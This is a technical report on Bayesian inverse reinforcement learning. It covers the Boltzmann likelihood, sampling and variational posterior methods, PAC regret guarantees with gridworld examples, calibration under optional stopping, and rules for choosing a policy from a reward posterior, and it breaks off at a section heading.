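# How many demonstrations Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning needs: sample complexity and regret guarantees

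## Learning a reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what an agent is trying to achieve from the way it acts. The agent is usually a human expert, and its goal is represented by a reward function, which gives each situation a numerical score. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward function and looks for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Russell (1998) posed the inverse problem in this form in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, though control theorists had worked on a closely related problem since the 1960s. Most people can drive a car, but almost nobody can write down a reward function for good driving. A learner that recovers one from watching an expert can plan for roads the expert never took.

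Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning returns a probability distribution over reward functions, whereas older methods return a single best guess. One can use this distribution to estimate how badly the learner's policy might perform and how many demonstrations would make a bad outcome unlikely.

### Markov decision processes

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step decisions under uncertainty. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $T(s'|s,a)$ that gives the probability of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $R(s)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by $\gamma$. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its return is the discounted sum of the rewards received by following it.

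Two quantities do most of the work. The value $V(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ onwards, and the action value, or Q-value, $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ first and following the policy afterwards. For the best possible policy, marked with a star, the Bellman equation ties them together:

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\,V^*(s'), \qquad V^*(s) = \max_a Q^*(s,a).$$

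*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) uses a 3×3 gridworld. The agent starts in the top left corner. The top right corner gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, and the square between them is unsafe and gives a reward of −30. To complete the example, we assume that the other seven squares give no reward, every move succeeds, the agent can move only to a neighbouring square, and $\gamma = 0.9$.

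Walking straight across the top row returns $0.9 \times (-30) + 0.81 \times 10 = -18.9$. The detour through the middle row takes four moves and returns $0.9^4 \times 10 = 6.56$. So at the start $Q^*(\text{right}) = -18.9$ and $Q^*(\text{down}) = 6.56$, and the best policy goes down.

### Many rewards, one behaviour

Now we hide the rewards and watch an expert who always takes the detour. Penalties of 5, 30 and 3,000 on the top centre square all fit this behaviour, because any penalty above about 1.7 makes the detour optimal. Doubling every reward on the grid also leaves the detour optimal. If every reward is zero, all policies tie, so the detour is still optimal.

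In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) identify degeneracy, where the data support many rewards, as a key issue in inverse reinforcement learning. They use a heuristic to choose among these rewards, picking the one that most sharply separates the observed policy from its alternatives.

More data does not remove the ambiguity about the reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study an expert who earns a small bonus for keeping its choices random. Even if the learner knows this expert's policy exactly, one number per state remains undetermined. For example, with nine states and four actions there are 36 rewards to find, but the policy supplies only three independent probabilities per state, or 27 in all, which leaves nine unknowns. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy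 Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, map this kind of ambiguity for several types of expert. They also point out that the ambiguity is harmless if all the remaining rewards lead to the same policy, but that this can change when the environment does.

### Bayes' rule over rewards

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed keeping all the candidate rewards and weighting them. The learner begins with a prior $P(R)$, which might be uniform over a range or favour rewards near zero if most states probably do not matter. It then treats each expert action as evidence about the reward. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the expert is trying to maximise reward rather than, say, exploring, and that its policy stays the same over time, so that its actions are independent given the reward and the states.

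The link from reward to action is the Boltzmann likelihood. A Boltzmann-rational expert picks each action with probability

$$P(a|s,R) = \frac{e^{\beta Q^*_R(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q^*_R(s,a')}},$$

where the rationality coefficient $\beta$ measures how closely the expert follows the best action. At $\beta = 0$ the expert acts at random, and as $\beta$ goes to infinity it becomes perfect. For a data set $D$ of state-action pairs, Bayes' rule gives the reward posterior:

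$$P(R|D) \propto P(R) \prod_{(s,a)\in D} P(a|s,R).$$

The gridworld is small enough to do this by hand. Suppose $\beta = 1$ and the learner knows everything except the reward for the top centre square. It assigns equal probability to a hazard reward, under which the square carries a penalty of 30, and a harmless reward, under which it carries no penalty. The expert moves down from the starting corner.

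Under the hazard reward the Q-values are 6.56 for down and −18.9 for right, so the expert goes down with probability indistinguishable from 1. Under the harmless reward the direct route is now the better one, at $0.81 \times 10 = 8.1$, and the expert goes down with probability $1/(1+e^{8.1-6.56}) = 0.177$. The posterior probability of the hazard reward is therefore

$$\frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.177} = 0.85.$$

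This one action has moved the odds from even to nearly six to one. If the expert were less reliable, with $\beta = 0.5$, the same action would have raised the probability only to 0.76, or odds of about three to one, because such an expert is more likely to go down by mistake.

The likelihood differs between the two rewards only in its denominator. The Q-value of going down is 6.56 under both rewards, so the numerators are identical, but the value of the action the expert turned down differs. Ramachandran and Amir fold the denominator into a single constant when they write out their posterior, but it depends on the reward, and later papers keep it in.

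This likelihood also gives little weight to the all-zero reward, though it doesn't rule it out. The all-zero reward predicts an expert who moves at random. The expert has two, three, four and three options at the four moves of the detour, so random movement produces that path with probability 1/72, about 0.014. Under the hazard reward, the probability is 0.34.

Other ambiguities remain. When Bajgar and colleagues gave their learner 50 expert steps in this gridworld and a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 10 on every square's reward, the posterior mostly concentrated around the true rewards, except at the goal. The goal's reward could be positive or mildly negative, because an expert may head for the exit only to escape worse squares.

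### Computing the posterior

With two candidate rewards, we had to plan twice, once to find the Q-values under each. But a realistic prior covers a continuum of rewards, and no formula gives the posterior directly. The standard method is Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of algorithms that move randomly through the space of rewards. At each step, the algorithm proposes a new reward and accepts or rejects it by comparing its posterior density with that of the current reward. If the chain runs for long enough, it visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability, so the rewards it visits serve as samples from the posterior.

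Evaluating the likelihood of a proposed reward requires its optimal Q-values, which normally means solving a planning problem for every sample. PolicyWalk, the original algorithm of Ramachandran and Amir, reduces this work by keeping the current best policy from one sample to the next. After each small change in the reward, it checks whether that policy is still optimal. Only if it is not does the algorithm plan again, starting from the old policy.

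ValueWalk, the 2024 algorithm of Bajgar and colleagues, turns the calculation round. It proposes Q-values and reads the reward off them, which takes one pass through the Bellman equation. At the starting corner of the gridworld, for instance, $R = 6.561 - 0.9 \times 7.29 = 0$, where 7.29 is the value of the square below. The shortcut also makes gradients cheap, so ValueWalk can use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampler that follows the slope of the posterior to make long moves that it will probably accept. Bajgar and colleagues timed it against plain PolicyWalk and against a PolicyWalk that they had upgraded with the same sampler. Successive samples in a chain resemble one another, so they counted seconds per effective (roughly, independent) sample:

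| Algorithm | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.0 | 246.4 |
| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian sampler | 0.80 | 4.2 | 18.4 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

With 144 states, drawing a thousand effective samples would take about 68 hours with plain PolicyWalk and about 13 minutes with ValueWalk. The better sampler gives a 13-fold speedup, and switching to Q-values gives a further 24-fold speedup.

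In *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023) estimate the likelihood without Q-values, using a separate collection of demonstrations by agents whose rewards are known. This removes planning from the sampling loop for anyone who has such a collection. They also object that a likelihood built on Q-values may not give a coherent Bayesian update. But the Boltzmann formula, when normalized, is an ordinary probability distribution over actions, so the objection seems to depend on whether real experts follow that distribution.

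Sampling still works poorly in large problems. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) replace it with variational inference, which approximates the posterior with a simpler distribution, here a Gaussian over Q-values. Their method, QVIRL, is the first Bayesian IRL method to learn from raw pixels. It did so on two Atari games, with 20 expert trajectories for each.

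A fast method is of little use if the distribution it produces is too narrow, because any guarantee computed from that distribution will then be false. On 100 random gridworlds of 64 states, QVIRL's 90% credible intervals contained the true reward in 90% of states, compared with 89% for ValueWalk. The figure was 52% for AVRIL, an earlier variational method that keeps only a single estimate of the Q-values.

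### What counts as a demonstration

Papers in this field use "demonstration" to mean either a single expert action in a known state or a whole trajectory of actions, so their sample counts are not comparable until the reader knows which unit each paper uses. The Bayesian update can use either. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that the data can even be disconnected state-action pairs.

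A trajectory of four actions is rarely worth four well-chosen single actions. In the gridworld, with $\beta = 1$ again, the four moves of the detour favour the hazard reward over the harmless one by very different amounts:

| Expert's move | Probability if hazard | Probability if harmless | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down from the start | 1.00 | 0.18 | 5.66 |
| Right, to the centre | 0.67 | 0.44 | 1.50 |
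| Right, to the edge | 0.70 | 0.41 | 1.70 |
| Up, to the goal | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1.00 |

Multiplying the ratios together raises the probability of the hazard reward from 0.5 to 0.935. If the expert is instead asked twice what to do in the starting corner and answers "down" both times, the probability rises to 0.970. Those two answers are more informative than the trajectory's four actions because the last action doesn't help identify the reward and the middle two help only a little.

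That comparison assumes the learner can make active queries, where it picks a state, sees what the expert does from there, updates its posterior and picks again. With passive data, the learner gets a fixed set of demonstrations, which cover only the states the expert happened to visit. The test of QVIRL on 64-state gridworlds used five trajectories of five steps, which cover at most 25 states.

Most active methods query the human for one action at a time. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) argue that people often find it more natural to provide whole trajectories, for example by driving a simulator for a while, than to label unrelated snapshots. Active learning also multiplies the computation needed, since the posterior changes after every answer. The experiments in *Toward Information Theoretic Active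 Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restarted the sampler from scratch after each query, with 100 warm-up steps and 200 collected samples each time.

The learner may not know the environment's dynamics, meaning the transition function. In that case, it can estimate the transitions from the data, or put a prior on them and infer them jointly with the reward. Knowing the dynamics matters for the unsafe square, which the expert never visits. A learner that knows them can tell that the expert passed up a shorter route through that square, and infers that the square has a low reward. When Bajgar and colleagues ran AVRIL on the gridworld without a transition model, its reward estimate for the unsafe square was no lower than for most other squares. They expect ValueWalk to fail in the same way without a model. Their 2025 work on guarantees assumes that the learner knows everything about the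 environment except the reward.

Brown and Niekum give the example of a hospital robot that has learned from demonstrations how to lift a patient out of bed. Before letting the robot try, people would want a high-confidence upper limit on its regret, which is how much lower its expected return is than the best policy's. If the limit were too high, the robot could ask for more demonstrations. How many would it need before its policy is reliable?

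## Stating the guarantee: what is bounded, and with what probability

To call a policy reliable, one has to say how much regret is acceptable and how sure the learner must be that the policy's regret is below that amount.

### Regret and immediate regret

For a reward $r$ and an apprentice policy $\pi$, regret is

$$R_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s_0}\left[V^*_r(s_0) - V^{\pi}_r(s_0)\right],$$

where the average runs over the possible starting states. Both values use the same reward, so regret is never negative. The comparison is with the best policy and not with the expert. A Boltzmann-rational expert makes mistakes, so an apprentice that has learned enough can outperform its teacher, as Bajgar and colleagues note in their 2025 work on guarantees.

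In the gridworld of the previous section, an apprentice that takes the shortcut through a square with a penalty of 30 has a regret of $6.56 - (-18.9) = 25.46$. One that takes the detour when the square is harmless has a regret of $8.1 - 6.56 = 1.54$.

Immediate regret is the value lost in a single state, $V^*_r(s) - Q^*_r(s,\pi(s))$, if the apprentice takes its own action once and acts optimally afterwards. Total regret is the sum of these losses, each weighted by the discounted number of times the apprentice expects to visit the state. The weights add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which gives

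$$R_r(\pi) \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\max_s \left[V^*_r(s) - Q^*_r(s,\pi(s))\right].$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a policy that loses 0.01 at every step has a regret of 0.1, and the bound is exact. For the unnecessary detour, the bound is 15.4, ten times the true regret, because the apprentice errs only once. Bajgar and colleagues use the inequality in reverse. If regret exceeds $\epsilon$, the immediate regret must exceed $(1-\gamma)\epsilon$ in some state, and the learner can ask the expert about that state.

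### The PAC condition

The learner does not know $r$, so regret is a random quantity whose distribution follows from the reward posterior. The PAC condition ("probably approximately correct") requires

$$P\left(R_r(\pi) \le \epsilon \mid D\right) \ge 1 - \delta,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the tolerance and $\delta$ is the posterior failure probability. The regret quantile at level $1-\delta$ is the smallest number that regret stays below or equals with posterior probability at least $1-\delta$. In finance the same quantity goes by the name of value at risk. The PAC condition holds exactly when this quantile is no larger than $\epsilon$. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn the condition into a stopping rule: the robot keeps asking for demonstrations until it holds.

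### What a tolerance of 0.1 means

Multiplying every reward by 100 leaves the best policy unchanged but multiplies every regret by 100, so a tolerance of 0.1 is meaningful only once the scale of the reward is set. Demonstrations from a perfect expert can't determine that scale. The penalties of 5, 30 and 3,000 all fit the detour, but they give the shortcut regrets of 2.96, 25.46 and 2,698.

A noisy expert is more informative than a noiseless one if the learner knows $\beta$. If a Boltzmann-rational expert goes down nine times as often as right, $\beta$ times the gap between the two Q-values is $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$, so the gap is 2.2 when $\beta = 1$ and 1.1 when $\beta = 2$. If the learner does not know $\beta$, the demonstrations do not determine the scale of the reward, because doubling $\beta$ and halving the reward produces the same behaviour.

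Skalse and colleagues prove in general that, with $\beta$ known, the expert's full policy determines the reward up to two kinds of change, neither of which rescales it. Potential shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, where $\Phi$ assigns any number to each state. S′-redistribution shifts reward among the possible next states while keeping the average the same. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states that two rewards give the same Boltzmann-rational policy if and only if they differ only in these ways.

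Neither change affects regret. The shaping terms cancel along a trajectory except for $-\Phi(s_0)$, which is the same for every policy, and redistribution does not alter expected rewards. A learner that knew the whole Boltzmann policy and $\beta$ could therefore compute the regret of any policy in that environment, even without the one number per state that no amount of data can determine.

Real data sets are small, so the prior does much to set the scale of the rewards. In their random gridworlds, Bajgar and colleagues draw each state's reward from a normal distribution with standard deviation 3, so their tolerance of 0.1 is a thirtieth of a standard deviation. In their structured gridworld, where unknown penalties run up to 100, the same tolerance is a thousandth of the range.

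Brown and Niekum fix the scale of the reward by writing it as a weighted sum of features and requiring the absolute weights to sum to 1. If the features lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, regret cannot exceed 10, so a tolerance of 0.1 is 1% of the largest possible regret.

Trinh and colleagues also normalise the regret, dividing it by the gap between the returns of the best policy and a uniformly random one. If the best policy returns 12, the apprentice 9 and the random policy 2, normalised regret is $3/10$, whatever the units. A figure like 30% is easy to understand. But normalising treats a reward under which little is at stake the same as one under which the apprentice could do great damage. Normalised regret also becomes unstable when the random policy is nearly optimal. The raw scale is probably better for someone worried about rare disasters.

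### Four different guarantees

Suppose the apprentice takes the shortcut, and the learner's posterior for the penalty on the top centre square is as follows.

| Penalty | Posterior probability | Regret of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 7.46 |
| 30 | 0.01 | 25.46 |

The expected regret is 0.49, and about half of it comes from the last row. The 95% regret quantile is 1.16, because penalties of 3 or less have a total probability of 0.97. The worst-case regret is 25.46. With a tolerance of 1, the expected regret is acceptable, and the policy meets the PAC condition for $\delta = 0.1$ but not for $\delta = 0.05$, since regret exceeds 1 with probability 0.08.

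A quantile of the regret does not depend on how large the regrets above it are. If the largest penalty were 3,000 instead of 30, the expected regret would rise to 27.2 and the worst case to 2,698, but the 95% quantile would still be 1.16.

A worst-case guarantee covers every reward compatible with the data. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) takes this approach, using the set of rewards that fit several imperfect demonstrators. Compatibility is clear-cut when the expert is perfect or its errors have a known limit. But a Boltzmann-rational expert takes every action with positive probability under every reward, so no demonstration rules a reward out. The worst case in the table would therefore stay at 25.46 however much data we collected.

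Worst-case bounds can also rank policies badly. Brown and Niekum compared three policies in a driving simulator, given one 100-action demonstration of safe driving. Their worst-case bound uses the reward that most penalises the difference between the policy's behaviour and the demonstrator's.

| Policy | Collisions | Worst-case bound | 95% quantile bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
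| Stays on the road, ignores cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Stays on the road, aims for cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The worst-case bound ranks the only safe driver last. The demonstrator had changed lanes at random, so the safe driver's preference for the right lane counted as a large departure from the demonstration, and the bound does not account for how implausible it is that lane choice matters more than avoiding crashes.

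The remaining kind of guarantee holds for every fixed true reward, with high probability over the data:

$$P_{D|r}\left(R_r(\pi_D) > \epsilon\right) \le \delta \quad \text{for every } r,$$

where $\pi_D$ is the policy the learner would choose after seeing $D$. No prior appears, and all the randomness is in the demonstrations. The table cannot supply this number, because it depends on what the learner would have done with data it did not see.

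*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) gives a simple argument of this type. If every state on the expert's possible paths has at least probability $p$ of appearing in a trajectory, the chance that $N$ trajectories miss at least one of the $S$ such states is at most $S(1-p)^N$. With 25 states and $p = 0.1$, 59 trajectories are enough to see them all with at least 95% probability, whichever reward the expert has. If the expert is deterministic, seeing each of these states once lets the method recover its target exactly.

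### Why the posterior probability can be trusted on average

A posterior probability of 95% describes the learner's belief. If the true reward is drawn from the prior and the learner computes the posterior exactly, it also describes how often the learner will be right.

The earlier choice between a hazard and a harmless square, at even odds and with $\beta = 1$, is a small example of this. Let $\epsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, and suppose the learner repeatedly asks the expert what to do in the starting corner. One answer of "right" nearly rules out the hazard, so the learner certifies the shortcut. Two answers of "down" raise the probability of a hazard to 0.970, so the learner certifies the detour. The learner therefore stops after one or two expert actions, depending on the answers.

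If the square is hazardous, the expert almost certainly goes down twice and the detour is correct. If the square is harmless, the expert goes down twice by mistake with probability $0.177^2 = 0.031$, and the detour then has a regret of 1.54, above the tolerance. Averaged over the prior, the learner fails in 1.6% of runs. Among runs that end in a detour, the share of failures is $0.0156/(0.5 + 0.0156) = 0.030$, which equals the failure probability under the learner's posterior.

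The general proof is short. Let $d$ be any data set at which the learner stops and certifies a policy $\pi_d$. It does so only if $P(R_r(\pi_d) > \epsilon \mid d) \le \delta$. Therefore

$$P(\text{certified and wrong}) = \sum_d P(d)\,P\left(R_r(\pi_d) > \epsilon \mid d\right) \le \delta \sum_d P(d) \le \delta.$$

The sum of $P(d)$ is the probability that the learner certifies a policy. Dividing by this probability shows that the share of errors among certified policies is also at most $\delta$.

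The stopping rule depends only on the data $d$, so once we know $d$, the fact that the learner stopped there adds no evidence about the reward and does not change the posterior. The same reasoning applies to a learner that uses past answers to choose its next query.

Statisticians have studied this fact in hypothesis testing as optional stopping. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald, 2018) proves that posterior odds remain valid at any data-dependent stopping time. *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (de Heide and Grünwald, 2017) describes a simulation by the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder with 40,000 runs. Each run stopped once the odds reached 10 to 1 either way, or after 25 observations. The stated odds matched the observed frequencies as well as they had with a fixed sample size.

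The theorem has conditions that are easy to break in practice. Deng, Lu and Chen say in *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain* (2016) that the posterior must use all the data collected up to the stopping time, and that the stopping rule must not depend on future data. Hendriksen and colleagues add that the prior must not depend on the stopping rule. Brown and Niekum delete duplicate state-action pairs before computing their posterior, because repeated pairs can dominate the likelihood. That may be sensible, but it makes nine answers of "down" and one of "right" count the same as one of each, and the theorem no longer applies.

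Their bound on the 95% quantile still exceeded the true regret 98% of the time on 200 random gridworlds with randomly drawn rewards. There is more reason to doubt approximate posteriors. QVIRL covers the true rewards about as often as it should, but it seems to be less accurate in the tail of the distribution, on which regret quantiles depend. When Bajgar and colleagues optimised policies for the worst tenth of cases, QVIRL's policy averaged 49.7 in those cases, compared with 62.1 for the policy from ValueWalk's samples, on a scale where 100 is the optimal return under the true reward.

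### One particular reward

The calibration theorem averages over the prior, so it allows a high failure rate at rewards with low prior probability. Suppose the learner starts with a probability of only 0.02 that the square is hazardous. The shortcut then meets the PAC condition at $\delta = 0.05$, and the learner certifies it without requesting any demonstrations. The learner's failure rate averaged over the prior is 2%, which satisfies the guarantee, but it fails every time the square is hazardous.

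If the prior gives reward $r$ probability $P(r)$, the failure rate when $r$ is true is at most $\delta/P(r)$, since otherwise that reward alone would push the average failure rate above $\delta$. With $\delta = 0.05$, this bound is 10% for a reward with prior probability 0.5, but a vacuous 250% for one with prior probability 0.02. Under a continuous prior, each reward has probability zero, so the theorem bounds only averages over regions of rewards.

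### From expected regret to the PAC condition

Expected regret is often easier to bound than a quantile, and Markov's inequality converts one into the other. Regret is never negative, so it is always at least $\epsilon$ times an indicator that equals 1 when regret exceeds $\epsilon$ and 0 otherwise. Taking posterior expectations gives

$$P\left(R_r(\pi) > \epsilon \mid D\right) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_r(\pi) \mid D]}{\epsilon}.$$

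An expected regret of at most $\epsilon\delta$ is therefore enough for the PAC condition. For $\epsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this bound is 0.05.

This route can give a loose bound. In the table of penalties, the expected regret of 0.49 implies only that regret exceeds 1 with probability at most 0.49, while the true probability is 0.08.

Conversely, a PAC guarantee bounds expected regret only if regret itself is capped. If regret can never exceed 10, as with Brown and Niekum's normalised weights, a policy that meets the PAC condition with $\epsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$ has an expected regret of at most $0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 10 = 1.45$.

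### Other probabilities in the same theorems

The posterior failure probability $\delta$ describes the uncertainty about the reward that remains after the demonstrations. The sampling error probability $\kappa$ is the chance that a computed bound is wrong, for instance because the learner estimated the quantile from too few posterior samples. More computation reduces the sampling error, but only more information about the reward can reduce the remaining uncertainty.

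Brown and Niekum write $\alpha$ for this report's $1-\delta$ and $\delta$ for its $\kappa$. Their "95% confidence bound on the 0.95 value at risk" therefore has $\delta = \kappa = 0.05$ in this report's notation. Under the conditions of the calibration theorem, the chance that true regret exceeds such a bound is at most $\delta + \kappa = 0.10$.

A forecast made before any data arrive also needs a failure probability $\kappa$, because the demonstrations might turn out to be uninformative. Applying Markov's inequality twice shows that the PAC condition will hold with probability at least $1-\kappa$ if the expected regret, averaged over the prior and over possible data sets, is at most $\epsilon\delta\kappa$. For $\epsilon = 1$ and $\delta = \kappa = 0.05$, an expected regret of at most 0.0025 is enough.

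Some theorems bound the expected number of demonstrations instead. Bajgar and colleagues, for example, bound the expected number of queries needed to reach the PAC condition. A budget equal to the average can fall short in a large share of runs. In the two-reward gridworld with even odds, the learner needs 1.59 expert actions on average, but it needs two in 59% of runs. If we know only that the expected number is at most 100, Markov's inequality guarantees that 2,000 will be enough with probability at least 95%.

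### Choosing between the Bayesian and the fixed-truth reading

The Bayesian guarantee applies to the policy and demonstrations at hand, and it remains valid even if the learner stops collecting demonstrations as soon as the results look good. Guarantees that treat the true reward as fixed need special care when the results determine when to stop. Deng and colleagues note that a conventional test with a 5% error rate will almost certainly reject a true hypothesis eventually if the experimenter checks after every observation and stops at the first significant result.

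The Bayesian guarantee also tends to need far fewer demonstrations. In Brown and Niekum's gridworlds, one trajectory of 100 steps gave an average bound of 0.94 on the 95% quantile. Syed and Schapire's bound, a standard fixed-truth bound, needs 23,146 trajectories to reach the same figure. The lack of a prior does not account for the whole gap, because Syed and Schapire's bound uses only average feature counts and leaves out which actions the expert turned down. One sharper analysis, *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), proves without a prior that a measure of the mismatch between the expert's trajectories and the learner's falls in proportion to $1/n$ after $n$ trajectories.

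The argument for the fixed-truth reading is that people rarely believe their priors. de Heide and Grünwald argue that only someone whose prior represents their beliefs well enough to bet on can rely fully on calibration under optional stopping. Most priors in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning are uniform or Gaussian for convenience. Hendriksen and colleagues accept average guarantees for exploratory work, but expect most researchers to want more when money or health is at stake. A hospital patient has one set of preferences, and a robot that does well on average over a convenient prior may still do badly for that patient.

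This objection is much weaker when the prior describes a real population. A company that has already taught robots to serve thousands of households could estimate the prior from those households, much as Deng and colleagues recommend learning it from past experiments. The probability in the guarantee would then be the fraction of customers for whom the bound holds.

The two readings also tend to converge as data accumulate. For the related problem of learning a policy from outcome data, *Nonparametric Bayesian Policy Learning* (2026) proves that, under a fixed truth, the posterior probability that regret exceeds a threshold goes to zero even as the threshold shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$. But a learner that uses a stopping rule to stop early may be far from that limit.

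A practical compromise is to use the Bayesian condition to decide when to stop, then test it by simulating an expert with each of the most worrying rewards and counting the failures. In the gridworld with a prior probability of 0.02 for the hazard, this test would reveal the 100% failure rate. Lowering $\delta$ from 0.05 to 0.002 fixes the problem by making the learner query the expert before it stops. The learner then needs about 1.2 expert actions on average if the square is harmless and six if it is hazardous, and it almost never certifies the shortcut through a hazard.

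## Turning the reward posterior into a policy

A learner can check the PAC condition only for a specific policy, so it first needs a rule for turning the reward posterior into a policy. Two rules can produce different policies from the same posterior, and one rule's policy may meet the condition several demonstrations before the other's.

A single decision with three actions is enough to separate most of the rules. Action 0 returns 0. One of actions 1 and 2 returns +50 and the other returns −100, and the learner considers both orders equally likely. The best action returns 50 either way, which gives these regrets:

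| Action | Regret if action 1 is good | Regret if action 2 is good | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 0 | 150 | 75 |
| 2 | 150 | 0 | 75 |

Action 0 is certainly not the best action, but it has the lowest expected regret.

### The mean reward

The simplest rule is to average the reward over the posterior and plan as if the average were the true reward. In the example, the mean returns are 0, −25 and −25, so the learner picks action 0 and is certain to have a regret of 50.

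Ramachandran and Amir proved that this policy minimises expected regret if the learner knows the dynamics. Let $d_\pi(s,a)$ be the discounted number of times that policy $\pi$ is expected to take action $a$ in state $s$. This number depends on the policy and the transitions but not on the reward, so the return is a weighted sum of rewards:

$$V^\pi_r = \sum_{s,a} d_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a).$$

The average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. If $\bar r$ is the posterior mean reward, then $\mathbb{E}[V^\pi_r \mid D] = V^\pi_{\bar r}$, and therefore

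$$\mathbb{E}[R_r(\pi) \mid D] = \mathbb{E}[V^*_r \mid D] - V^\pi_{\bar r}.$$

The first term is the same for every policy, so the policy with the highest return under $\bar r$ has the lowest expected regret. For action 1 in the example, the formula gives $50 - (-25) = 75$, as in the table. Once the learner has its posterior samples, it needs to solve only one more planning problem to apply the rule.

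The proof fails when the transitions are uncertain, because return is not linear in them. Suppose a state gives a reward of 1 per step, and the agent either stays there forever or leaves after one step, with equal probability. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the state is worth 10 or 1, so 5.5 on average. Planning with the average transition probabilities, which give a 50% chance of staying at each step, would value it at $1/(1-0.45) = 1.82$.

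Ramachandran and Amir also state the theorem for every norm of the list of regrets across starting states, but it holds for sums over states and not for the maximum. Suppose there are two equally likely rewards and two starting states. In the first state, the mean rule's choice has a regret of 10 under the first reward and 0 under the second. In the second state, one option has regrets of 0 and 9, and the other has regrets of 10 and 0. The mean rule selects the first option because its regret averages 4.5 instead of 5. The larger of the two states' regrets is then 10 under the first reward and 9 under the second, an average of 9.5. With the other option it would have been 10 and 0, an average of 5.

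### The most probable reward

Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, plan instead for the reward with the highest posterior density, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) reward. They search for it by gradient ascent, which avoids sampling but may stop at a local maximum. They also show that several earlier methods that return a single reward estimate are special cases of MAP estimation, each with its own prior and likelihood.

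Their example against using the posterior mean reward is a chain of five states. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other always jumps back to the left end. The true reward is 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 in between, so the best policy tries to move right in every state. The learner sees the optimal action in all five states and has to infer only the two end rewards. The policy for the mean reward still chooses the jump at the left end, where the expert tried to move right, while the policy for the MAP reward matches the expert's.

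However, the set-up favours the MAP rule. Choi and Kim centre their normal priors on the true rewards but restrict every reward to between 0 and 1. This restriction leaves the peak of the prior at the true rewards but moves the prior means to about 0.47 and 0.54, so a learner that plans with the mean starts by treating the two ends as nearly equal. With a uniform prior, the mean policy does worse still and jumps back from two states, while the MAP policy again matches the expert's.

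Choi and Kim also compared the rules on gridworlds, using ten trajectories of 50 steps. With 576 states, 36 unknown weights and the correct Gaussian prior, regret was 0.16 for the MAP reward and 2.21 for the mean. With 144 weights the figures were much closer, at 0.45 and 0.54. In one larger grid with a uniform prior, the mean did better, with regret of 0.35 against 1.63. No rule can beat the exact posterior mean on average when the prior and likelihood are right, by the linearity argument, so the large gap in the first comparison probably comes from a sampler that had not converged or from experts who did not follow the Boltzmann model.

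The MAP rule has no regret guarantee of its own. In the three-action example the two rewards tie, so the learner takes action 1 or 2 and risks a regret of 150. The rule can also choose a bad action when similar rewards split the probability. Suppose one reward makes action 1 good and has probability 0.4, and two slightly different rewards make action 2 good and have probability 0.3 each. The MAP rule selects action 1, which is bad with probability 0.6.

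### The action most likely to be optimal

Adding up the probabilities of all the rewards that favour each action fixes this problem. In each state, Bajgar and colleagues count how often each action has the highest Q-value among the posterior samples and choose the action with the highest count. At least one action must be optimal, so with $|A|$ actions the chosen one is optimal with probability at least $1/|A|$, or 25% with four actions.

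The rule applies while the learner is still collecting demonstrations, and the bound on the number of queries depends on it. If the current action has a fair chance of being optimal but some chance of being badly wrong, the expert's choice helps show which it is.

This rule has two weaknesses when used to choose the final policy. It ignores how much each action could gain or lose, so in the three-action example it never selects action 0, even though the other actions may lose 150. It also chooses the action in each state separately. With three states and three equally likely rewards, each chosen action can be optimal under two of the rewards while the policy as a whole is optimal under none.

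### A regret quantile

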